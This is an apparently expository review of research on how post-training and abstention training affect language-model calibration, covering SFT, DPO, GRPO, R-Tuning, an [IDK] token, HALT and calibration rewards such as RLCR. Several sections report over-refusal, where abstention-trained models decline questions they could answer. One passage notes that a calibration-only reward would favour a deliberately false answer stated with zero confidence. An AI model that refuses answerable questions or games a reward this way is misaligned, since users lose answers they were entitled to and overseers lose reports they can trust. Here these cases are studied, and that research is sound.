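Supervised fine-tuning often harms calibration, even though it uses the same loss as pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that calibration became significantly worse after instruction tuning in various open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. However, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that in models that take images as well as text, fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed.

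Olmo2-7B is useful for studying how post-training affects calibration because its developers released a version from each stage. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these versions on TriviaQA with three measures of confidence. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

| ECE when confidence is | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
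|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated in words | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Based on agreement among samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Measured by average token probability, Olmo2's calibration was worse than its base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and it worsened further after both DPO and RLVR. But its other two calibration scores, including the one based on stated confidence, improved at each of these later stages. Whether DPO and RLVR appear to harm calibration therefore depends on the measure used.

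Average token probability is also a crude measure of confidence in an answer. In "The capital of France is Paris", most of the words are easy to predict, so the average can be high even if "Paris" is a guess. A change in the average may therefore partly reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers. Tan and colleagues recovered much of the lost calibration by applying a simple linear transformation to the model's internal state, which suggests that the base model's information about its errors survives post-training.

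This is consistent with the mathematics, which guarantees calibration only if the model doesn't overfit and the new examples are of the same kind as the training data. Instruction tuning can easily violate both conditions, because its datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining and helpful conversations are not much like trivia tests.

The conversational format may also reduce calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so the model's confidence must be wrong in at least one of them.

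### Training one model in different ways

The cleanest way to compare training methods is to start from the same model and use the same data. Xie, Liu and Yao trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each, on seven tasks including classification, trivia and school mathematics. For classification, they measured the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

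| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced calibration error far more than GRPO and DPO, which lowered it only slightly. Xie and colleagues attribute that slight reduction to higher accuracy. The starting model's developers had already used reinforcement learning as the last stage of its training. The experiment therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning can correct a model's overconfidence and that GRPO and DPO mostly fail to, but it does not show that GRPO and DPO make a well-calibrated model's calibration worse. Xie and colleagues also argue that PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, causes overconfidence, but their argument is purely theoretical,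 and they did not train a model with PPO.

Supervised fine-tuning may have done so well in this experiment, when it harmed calibration in others, because of the data used. Xie and colleagues trained the model on correct labels for the classification tasks and on examples that asked whether one of its own answers was correct, so it learned to predict the same things that the calibration test measured. In ordinary instruction tuning, a model learns to imitate good responses instead.

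The improvement made confidence thresholds more useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents for a trivia question whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25 to 31 percent, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change in threshold increased the rate from 2 to 84 percent. A developer who used the starting model's confidence to decide when it should abstain would have the same problem, because moving the threshold would barely change its coverage.

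In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this overconfidence. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on two tasks, answering multiple-choice common-sense questions and detecting unsafe content, with 500 examples from each. The supervised models learned to output the correct decision directly. The GRPO models reasoned first and earned 1 point for a correct decision. Training included no penalty for moving away from the starting model, an omission they describe as common practice. The results for the smallest and largest models on the common-sense questions were typical.

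| Model | Measure | Start | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 67.5% | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ECE | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | ECE | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |

A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the starting and GRPO models were close to this extreme. For example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 0.26 and an ECE of 0.244 after GRPO. Its ECE fell during training because it made fewer mistakes, not because it became less certain of its wrong answers. The supervised models were also better calibrated than the GRPO models on two related datasets that they had not trained on.

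To see whether reinforcement learning could have done better, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models. Between 95 and almost 100 percent of the responses gave the final decision a probability above 0.99. They conclude that there were no calibrated responses to reinforce. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one would not have favoured calibrated responses even if they had been common.

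They then tested what the final token's probability measures. They took responses in which the model was almost certain and replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to the opposite decision. In 92 to 100 percent of cases, the model switched to the new decision, again with near certainty. The final token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to a decision, not how likely the decision is to be right. A model might conclude "safe" in six samples out of ten and "unsafe" in the other four, and be 99 percent certain every time. Its uncertainty would be visible only by comparing the samples.

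Some of the difference in calibration between the supervised fine-tuning and GRPO models may come from reasoning rather than the loss function. The supervised models answered without reasoning, so their uncertainty could appear in the final token, while the GRPO models had usually reached a conclusion before that token.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods for models that all reason before they answer. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned from a stronger teacher model's correct solutions, using cross-entropy. The second used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

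Their confidence score measures how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on a few possible next tokens. The experiment shows how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what a developer needs to choose which answers to withhold. It can't show whether the models were calibrated, because the score is not a probability of being right.

Before reasoning began, the distilled model's confidence best predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.59 for the starting model and 0.53 for the supervised fine-tuned model. The reinforcement learning model scored 0.32, worse than chance, so it tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. During reasoning, the supervised fine-tuned model's confidence was the most useful for abandoning bad attempts early. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition,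 stopping low-confidence attempts raised that model's accuracy from 19 to 27 percent and used only 30 percent of the tokens.

Reinforcement learning did better after reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote over all of them, then over only the tenth with the highest confidence.

| Training | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
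| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Distillation gave the best signal at the start but a misleading one by the end, when the model was more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. This happened even though distillation trains the model to match a full set of token probabilities, as pretraining does in effect. After training with a reward for correct answers, by contrast, the model's confidence ranked its finished solutions well. The results come from one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and some of the tests are small, but they make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning simply destroys a model's information about its own errors.

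### The loss function or abstention?

None of these experiments was designed to teach a model to abstain, yet calibration still got worse, so abstention training can't be a necessary part of the explanation. The objective is a better candidate, because a reward for correct answers favours overconfidence even in a two-answer example, and cross-entropy does not. Part of the observed change may still come from overfitting, unfamiliar questions, or reasoning that settles on an answer before the final token, so that the token's probability no longer reflects the model's uncertainty.

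If the loss function is the main cause, the effect of abstention training should depend on how developers do it. Supervised examples of "I don't know" use cross-entropy, which does not inherently favor overconfidence, although the results for instruction tuning show that models trained with it can still become overconfident. With reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on what developers reward, including whether an abstention scores higher than a mistake.

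Suppose the model in the 60/40 example can also abstain. It starts by saying "I don't know" 20 percent of the time, A 48 percent and B 32 percent, and abstentions earn 0 points, the same as mistakes. With β = 0.05, training cuts the abstention rate to about one in 400,000 and makes the model overconfident in A, raising its probability to 98.8 percent.

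## What happens when models are taught to abstain from examples?

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to give it examples to imitate. Most such methods first test the model on every question in a training set. The developer keeps the correct answer as the target where the model was right and replaces it with "I don't know" (IDK) where the model was wrong, then trains the model on both kinds of example with the usual cross-entropy loss. The developer has to repeat the test for every new model, because models differ in which questions they answer correctly.

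In theory, training on examples that replace a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" (IDK) should teach it both when to abstain and how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a set, and it gets 60 percent of them right. Its training examples then contain its own answer 60 percent of the time and IDK the other 40 percent. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so training pushes the model to give IDK a probability of 40 percent, equal to its error rate. If the model always gives its most probable response, it will abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50 percent. That is the best policy when a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains.

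### Replacing wrong answers

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested this recipe on three open models: OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. They trained the models separately on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country someone is a citizen of, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They kept about half of each dataset's subjects out of training. Each model attempted each question once, and one version of the method replaced the answers to questions the model got wrong with phrases such as "It is impossible to know".

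The paper reports accuracy on answered questions and the share answered. Multiplying them gives the results per 100 questions.

| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | R-Tuning: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, trained subjects | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, new subjects | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 / 70 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, ParaRel, trained subjects | 61 / 39 | 37 / 8 / 55 |
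| OpenLLaMA-3B, ParaRel, new subjects | 39 / 61 | 18 / 23 / 59 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, trained subjects | 33 / 67 | 4 / 5 / 90 |

In the first row, abstention removed about 28 mistakes and about 28 correct answers, so it was worthwhile only if a mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good. LLaMA-7B declined to answer nine out of ten MMLU questions and still got more than half of the rest wrong.

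Zhang and colleagues also asked questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal called the Leogoteo lives. The models trained this way refused at least 97 percent of them. These refusal rates mean little unless we also know how often the models answer similar questions that do have answers.

### Changing the loss

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoid labelled questions altogether. They add a new token, [IDK], to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text with a modified loss. Whenever the model's most probable next token is not the one in the text, part of the target moves to [IDK]. The part that moves is

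λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and before the last word the model gives "Germany" a probability of 60 percent and "France" 20 percent. Then λ is ⅓, and the training target is 67 percent "France" and 33 percent [IDK]. If "France" had been the model's top choice, λ would have been zero, and an extra penalty would have discouraged any probability on [IDK].

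The factor of ½ keeps [IDK] from being a better target than the correct token in any single example. [IDK] can still be the better target over many examples, because the correct token changes from one example to the next while [IDK] stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues call λ an uncertainty factor, but it measures how far the correct token's probability is below that of the model's top prediction. It is close to its maximum when the model is confidently wrong, and zero when the model gives all 365 birthdays the same probability.

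The method also can't distinguish ignorance from a sentence that could continue in several ways. In the collection of text where "tuna" is followed by "sandwich" 60 percent of the time and "salad" 40 percent, a model with exactly these probabilities has nothing left to learn. But λ is ⅙ every time "salad" appears, so a sixth of the target moves to [IDK]. The targets then average 60 percent "sandwich", 33 percent "salad" and 7 percent [IDK], and a model that moves towards them loses some next-token calibration by design. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be ill-posed for some tokens and suggest restricting it to those that carry facts, such as names.

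Even so, the method worked well on Mistral-7B after training on a billion tokens. On TriviaQA, rephrased as sentences to complete, accuracy on answered questions rose from 52 to 72.5 percent. The model still answered 52 percent of all questions correctly, which implies a coverage of about 72 percent. It lost more correct answers on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 35.5 to 78.1 percent, but coverage fell to about 26 percent and the share of all questions answered correctly fell to 20.5 percent. Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed almost nothing, so the gains did not come from new knowledge.

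A method that required no training came close to the [IDK] token's performance. It sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with similar meanings and abstained if no group held a majority. On TriviaQA, 68.5 percent of the answers it gave were right, and it answered 52.5 percent of all the questions correctly. The [IDK] token's main advantage over this method is that it needs only one response per question.

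The new loss can also fail. Without the factor of ½ and the extra penalty, models learned to put most of their probability on [IDK] everywhere. Even with both, training destabilised the two smallest models, which have 70 million and 160 million parameters. At the worst point, all of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were wrong.

Cohen and colleagues present this as a "novel calibration method". Their main results are precision, recall and how often the model chose [IDK] when the original model would have been wrong and when it would have been right. These results show that the model abstains selectively, but none of them measures calibration error, so they don't show that its probabilities match its accuracy.

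### Keeping the parts a model gets right

Replacing a whole answer when only part of it is wrong discards the correct parts. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, trim the answer instead. The pretrained model writes a response after seeing four examples, and a program splits it into fragments, such as single facts, reasoning steps or lines of code. Llama3-405B, a much larger model, then checks the fragments against a reference. In a biography, where the facts don't depend on each other, the method deletes the false ones. In mathematics, medicine and coding, where each step may depend on the last, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

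The developer can adjust how cautious the model becomes by choosing which responses to train it on. The pretrained model writes five responses to each prompt, and the method ranks them by the share of fragments that are correct. Training on trimmed versions of the lower-ranked responses gives a more cautious model.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B. The most cautious version of Llama3-70B, trained on all four subjects together, got 87 percent of its fragments right, compared with 51 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness, the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, was 25 percent. (The 53 percent in the paper's abstract is relative to the ordinary model's completeness.) For an answer that needs 20 fragments, these averages would mean about five right and fewer than one wrong, compared with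 about nine right and nine wrong after ordinary fine-tuning.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the reader. GPT-5, used as a judge, chose a moderately cautious version over the base model on 66 percent of biographies but on only 42 to 45 percent of prompts in the other subjects. Another version writes the full answer but marks the doubtful part as uncertain.

The paper justifies HALT by citing evidence that language models are internally calibrated, but it doesn't measure calibration before or after training. Its results concern correctness and completeness.

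### Labels that go stale

All these labels describe the model as it was when tested, but fine-tuning changes the model. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this change in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MMLU questions it already answered best. Among questions where the model had given the correct answer a probability below 50 percent before fine-tuning, that probability rose for 69 percent, though not necessarily enough to make the model's answer correct. Any of these questions that the model became able to answer would still have carried the label IDK.

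R-Tuning's results fit this explanation. On the ParaRel subjects used in training, its three models answered 44 to 45 percent of the questions. The same models got 36 to 42 percent right before training and 61 to 67 percent right after ordinary fine-tuning. The share they answered after R-Tuning is therefore much closer to their accuracy before training than to their accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the gap with ordinary fine-tuning may arise because the models learned fewer facts, since an example that says IDK teaches none.

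Stale labels would also harm calibration. Suppose a model is right 42 percent of the time when it is tested to create the labels, and 67 percent of the time after training. If it learns the labels perfectly, it will say it is unsure with 58 percent probability. But it would be wrong only 33 percent of the time, so it would be underconfident by 25 percentage points. Cross-entropy can't correct this, because the model already fits the labels perfectly.

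Researchers have tried several remedies. Zhu and colleagues first run a rehearsal, then drop the IDK examples that the rehearsed model handles better than the original did. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler approach of fine-tuning on one part of the data, testing the resulting model on another part, relabeling its mistakes and training again. After a first stage of ordinary R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on whichever response to each example, the answer or IDK, already had the lower loss. On ParaRel's new subjects, this raised LLaMA-13B's coverage from 30 to 56 percent but lowered its accuracy on answered questions from 76 to 60 percent.

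### Refusing questions the model could answer

Over-refusal occurs when a model declines questions that it could have answered. Zhu and colleagues report that training on IDK labels reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 45 to 29 percent on TriviaQA, and from 25 to 16 percent on Natural Questions. They blame stale labels and similar questions with opposite labels. If a model gets one question right and a nearly identical one wrong, it has to learn to answer the first and decline the second.

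Some of this loss follows from the recipe, since at a threshold of 50 percent, a model that is right on 40 percent of a group of similar questions should decline all of them.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) is a benchmark for models that can use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. Trust-Align, a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain, declined 395 questions that had answers. The model it was fine-tuned from got 43 percent of them right. The 7-billion-parameter version declined 401 such questions, and its starting model got 52 percent of those right. Declining a typical question in these groups is sensible if mistakes are heavily penalized, and close to neutral if a mistake loses one point. The smaller model's 395 questions were not unusually hard, since other systems got 66 percent of them right, compared with 69 percent of all answerable questions.

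The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which was trained to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if it could have answered without them. But *DeclineCraft* found the same pattern in all three abstention-trained models it tested. They abstained more and answered less, and their combination of the two was no better than what other systems already achieved.

A better test of what the model knows should produce better labels. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives Llama 3.2-3B five attempts at each question and adds an IDK token only if all five fail. It also gives more weight in training to questions the model knows well. When the researchers reran R-Tuning on the same model, the trained model attached IDK to 44 percent of its correct answers on science questions, 50 percent on general ones and 75 percent on medical ones. With their own method, these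 shares were 4, 11 and 22 percent.

The marking method matters too. The model failed all five attempts on 40 percent of the science questions when its answers had to match the reference answer exactly, but on 14 percent when another language model acted as judge. The judge agreed with human markers far more often than exact matching did, so exact matching would have taught the model to say IDK to many questions it had answered correctly in other words.

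The paper describes the result as "better-calibrated uncertainty-aware behavior", but it measures only where IDK appears. Requiring five failures also lowers the accuracy below which a question is likely to be labelled IDK. If a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, it has a 70 percent chance of failing one attempt but only a 17 percent chance of failing all five. A model trained on such labels says IDK less often, which would tend to reduce false alarms even if the model were no better at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

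### Learning what unanswerable questions look like

A model can fit its IDK examples without learning anything about its own knowledge if the questions it should decline share some feature. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested this with questions about a robot's surroundings, where the right decision depends on what the robot can see. Fine-tuned models gave the same response to the same question in different scenes. Simple classifiers that read only the question did as well as the fine-tuned models. Words such as "who" and "design" disproportionately affected whether a model abstained.

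Tests of abstention can hide this problem because unanswerable questions often look odd. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a benchmark in which some unanswerable questions are made by replacing a noun in an ordinary question with an invented word. A model could decline to answer those because of the invented word and still make up a birthday for a real person with an ordinary name.

A shortcut of this kind should fail on new subjects, and OpenLLaMA-3B's results on ParaRel suggest that it does. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 83 percent on trained subjects to 44 percent on new ones, but the share of questions it answered barely changed, falling from 45 to 41 percent. LLaMA-13B did better on new subjects, where it answered 30 percent of questions, down from 44 percent, and 76 percent of its answers were still right.

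Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks, and find that training on several datasets at once improves it. *KARL* (2026) argues instead that supervised methods memorise patterns of refusal and generalise poorly. The ParaRel results support Zhang and colleagues for one model and *KARL* for another. Separate selectors can also generalise poorly, as Terven and colleagues found on NQ-Open.

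### Which examples teach a model to abstain

Ordinary fine-tuning data also affect abstention, even when nobody designed them to. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced this effect to individual examples in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave every fine-tuning example z an influence score,

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and f measures how much probability the model assigns to abstaining responses to 300 selected questions. Most of these questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. L is the loss on the example, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight would make abstention more likely.

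One high-scoring example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. A low-scoring example paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison of them.

Luo and colleagues then changed the 2.5 percent of examples with the highest or lowest scores and trained the models again. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in these examples worked much better. The models abstained on more of the unanswerable test questions when the new responses were abstentions, and on fewer when they were direct answers. Both effects were considerably larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

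This suggests that a developer can use a few well-chosen examples to change when a model abstains. It also means that, even in a large dataset, a few confident responses to unanswerable questions could undo some of the effect of abstention training. The gains were largest on the two kinds of question used to compute the scores and much smaller on subjective or underspecified ones, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to answer in general.

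The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model abstains when a question has an answer that the model hasn't learned, and it provides no evidence about calibration.

### Calibration before and after

Of the three main methods, R-Tuning comes closest to measuring how abstention training affects correctness calibration. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the model first answers each training question ten times. They then label the half of the questions with the least consistent answers "I am unsure" and the rest "I am sure", and keep the correct answer in both cases. The fine-tuned model therefore always gives an answer and says whether it is sure.

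| Test | ECE after uncertainty training | ECE after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 0.018–0.064 | 0.228–0.255 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.054–0.132 | 0.258–0.291 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 0.092–0.212 | 0.239–0.246 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 0.078–0.172 | 0.200–0.258 |

The ranges cover the three models, and uncertainty training gave the lower error for every model on every test. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that teaching a model about its ignorance must damage correctness calibration. But the table doesn't compare the models with their versions before fine-tuning, and it measures confidence in different ways. The ordinary models' confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agree, while the uncertainty-trained models' confidence draws on what they learned to say about how sure they are.

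The word "sure" was less informative than the table suggests. LLaMA-7B gave it an average probability of 50 percent on the ParaRel subjects it was trained on, where 65 percent of its answers were right. The researchers had labelled half of the training questions "sure", so the model seems to have learned the labelling rule instead of its own accuracy. The confidence score used to calculate the low ECE averaged 71 percent, apparently because it also includes the model's probability for the answer itself.

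Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the link between abstention and calibration more directly in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, using Qwen and LLaMA models that read retrieved documents before answering. They compared R-Tuning with a second method, which puts both relevant and irrelevant documents into the training prompts and teaches the model to abstain only if neither its own knowledge nor the documents can supply the answer. R-Tuning increased over-refusal, while the second method reduced it. Better refusals did not reliably improve calibration or lead to more correct answers.

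They measure calibration with the Brier score and base confidence mainly on agreement among 16 sampled answers. The score excludes refusals, so a change in it could come from changes in which questions the model answers, in its accuracy, or in its calibration.

Ordinary fine-tuning often harms calibration by itself, so it must also be ruled out as the cause. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration more the longer it ran and the more alike the examples were. Abstention datasets contain thousands of nearly identical responses, so they might do the same damage through repetition alone. To check this, researchers could train a second copy of the model on equally repetitive examples unrelated to uncertainty, then make both copies answer every question.

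## What happens when models are rewarded for abstaining?

Training examples that say "I don't know" become outdated because they describe the model as it was before training. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's current responses. The developer has to decide how many points to give for an abstention and how many to subtract for a mistake.

### One penalty, one threshold

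The scoring rule behind behavioural calibration can serve as the reward. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" (IDK) and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right, p, is above t. Many papers set the penalty, λ, directly, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). An ordinary correctness reward has no penalty, so its threshold is zero and abstaining never does better than answering.

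A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains the model to apply only one confidence cut-off. With a penalty of 1, the best policy is to answer every question on which the model has a 51 percent or a 99 percent chance of being right, and the model gets no extra reward for distinguishing between them.

The reward also does nothing to keep the model's sampling frequencies meaningful. In the earlier question, answer A is right 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent. With the same penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0.05), the formula for the best policy gives these results.

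| Penalty for a mistake | Threshold | A | B | IDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| 1 point | 50% | 99.2% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 3 points | 75% | 0.001% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Both trained models make the right decision. With a 60 percent chance of being right, a model should answer at a threshold of 50 percent and abstain at 75. But sampling either model many times would not recover the 60 percent figure. The first model's samples would suggest a 99 percent probability for A, so it has lost its semantic calibration even though it abstains correctly.

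### Varying the threshold

If the threshold varies, the model needs to know its chance of being right, because any value might turn out to be the cut-off. The average over thresholds that linked abstention decisions to the Brier score can therefore serve as a reward for training. It multiplies the score at each threshold by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Without this weight, the highest thresholds would dominate, since a mistake at 99 percent costs 99 points. For a model with confidence q, the average is

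½ [c − (q − c)²]

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses exactly the expression in brackets as its reward. In its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and a numerical confidence q. It gets 1 point if the answer is correct and loses the squared error of q either way. Halving a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so training on varied thresholds and training on stated confidence have the same optimum.

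To see what that optimum is, take the expected value of the RLCR reward for an answer with probability p of being right:

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. Rewarding correctness as well as calibration matters because a reward for calibration alone can favor wrong answers. If the model lost only the squared error, a deliberately false answer with a confidence of zero would score 0, the best possible score, while an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would lose 0.25 on average.

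Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared error. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct earns an average of 0.5 for correctness and loses 0.69 for uncertainty, so the deliberately false answer again scores higher. This happens whenever the honest answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem if correctness carries enough weight.

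Even the squared error gives a weak incentive on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 10 percent increases p² by only 0.01. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving correctness more than one point. Ma and colleagues also object that accuracy and calibration can conflict during training, even if one policy is best for both.

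### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, in two experiments. The first used 20,000 examples based on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed both paragraphs from a third of the examples and one from another third, so many questions were hard to answer from the text supplied. The second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. In each experiment, they also trained a copy of the model that was rewarded only for correctness, and asked it for its confidence only at test time.

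| Training data | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets | ECE on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
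| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved the calibration of stated confidence with little loss of accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table supports this only for unfamiliar datasets. The correctness reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on the kind of question used in training. That improvement came from higher accuracy, as it did with Yaldiz and colleagues' models. The HotpotQA model was wrong 37 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had always stated complete confidence.

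The improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward, not from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to do this analysis before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long.

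A low ECE still leaves room for improvement. The RLCR model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. A forecaster who gave every answer a confidence of 62 percent, the model's overall accuracy, would have scored 0.24. The model's confidence therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. On unfamiliar datasets, its confidence in incompatible answers to the same question also sometimes added up to more than 100 percent.

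In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) derived the RLCR reward in the opposite direction, starting with behavioural calibration and averaging the scores over thresholds. At each threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 2t − 1 and a mistake −1. These are the weighted scores above, doubled and shifted by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model does. The model never has to abstain during training. It states a confidence, and a program withholds the answer if the confidence is below the user's threshold.

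The distribution of thresholds is a design choice. Wu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for the model under any distribution that covers the whole range. They also tried one concentrated near 0 and 1, which gives a reward similar to the logarithmic score but with a capped penalty.

They compared this strategy with two others on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. One used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. If the reward is for correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of the response estimates the chance that the answer is right. The third strategy, stating the threshold in the prompt, failed in early tests. The table gives the calibration error, measured with SmoothECE, for the other two. AIME and BeyondAIME contain difficult competition mathematics, and SimpleQA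 contains obscure factual questions.

| Source of confidence | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.330 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.821 |
| Stated, after correctness reward | 0.223 | 0.301 | 0.560 | – |
| Stated, after averaged-threshold reward | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.177 | 0.459 |
| Critic | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.665 |

The averaged-threshold reward again improved calibration without reducing accuracy. On BeyondAIME, the model got 39.5 percent of problems right, compared with 36.1 percent after training on correctness alone.

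On SimpleQA, the 4-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.459, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on a par with both of these much larger models. The small model answered only 6 percent of the questions correctly, so it would have had almost no calibration error if it had given every answer a confidence of 6 percent. Its actual error means that it was still very overconfident. Its confidence did become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of what it learned from mathematics carried over to factual questions.

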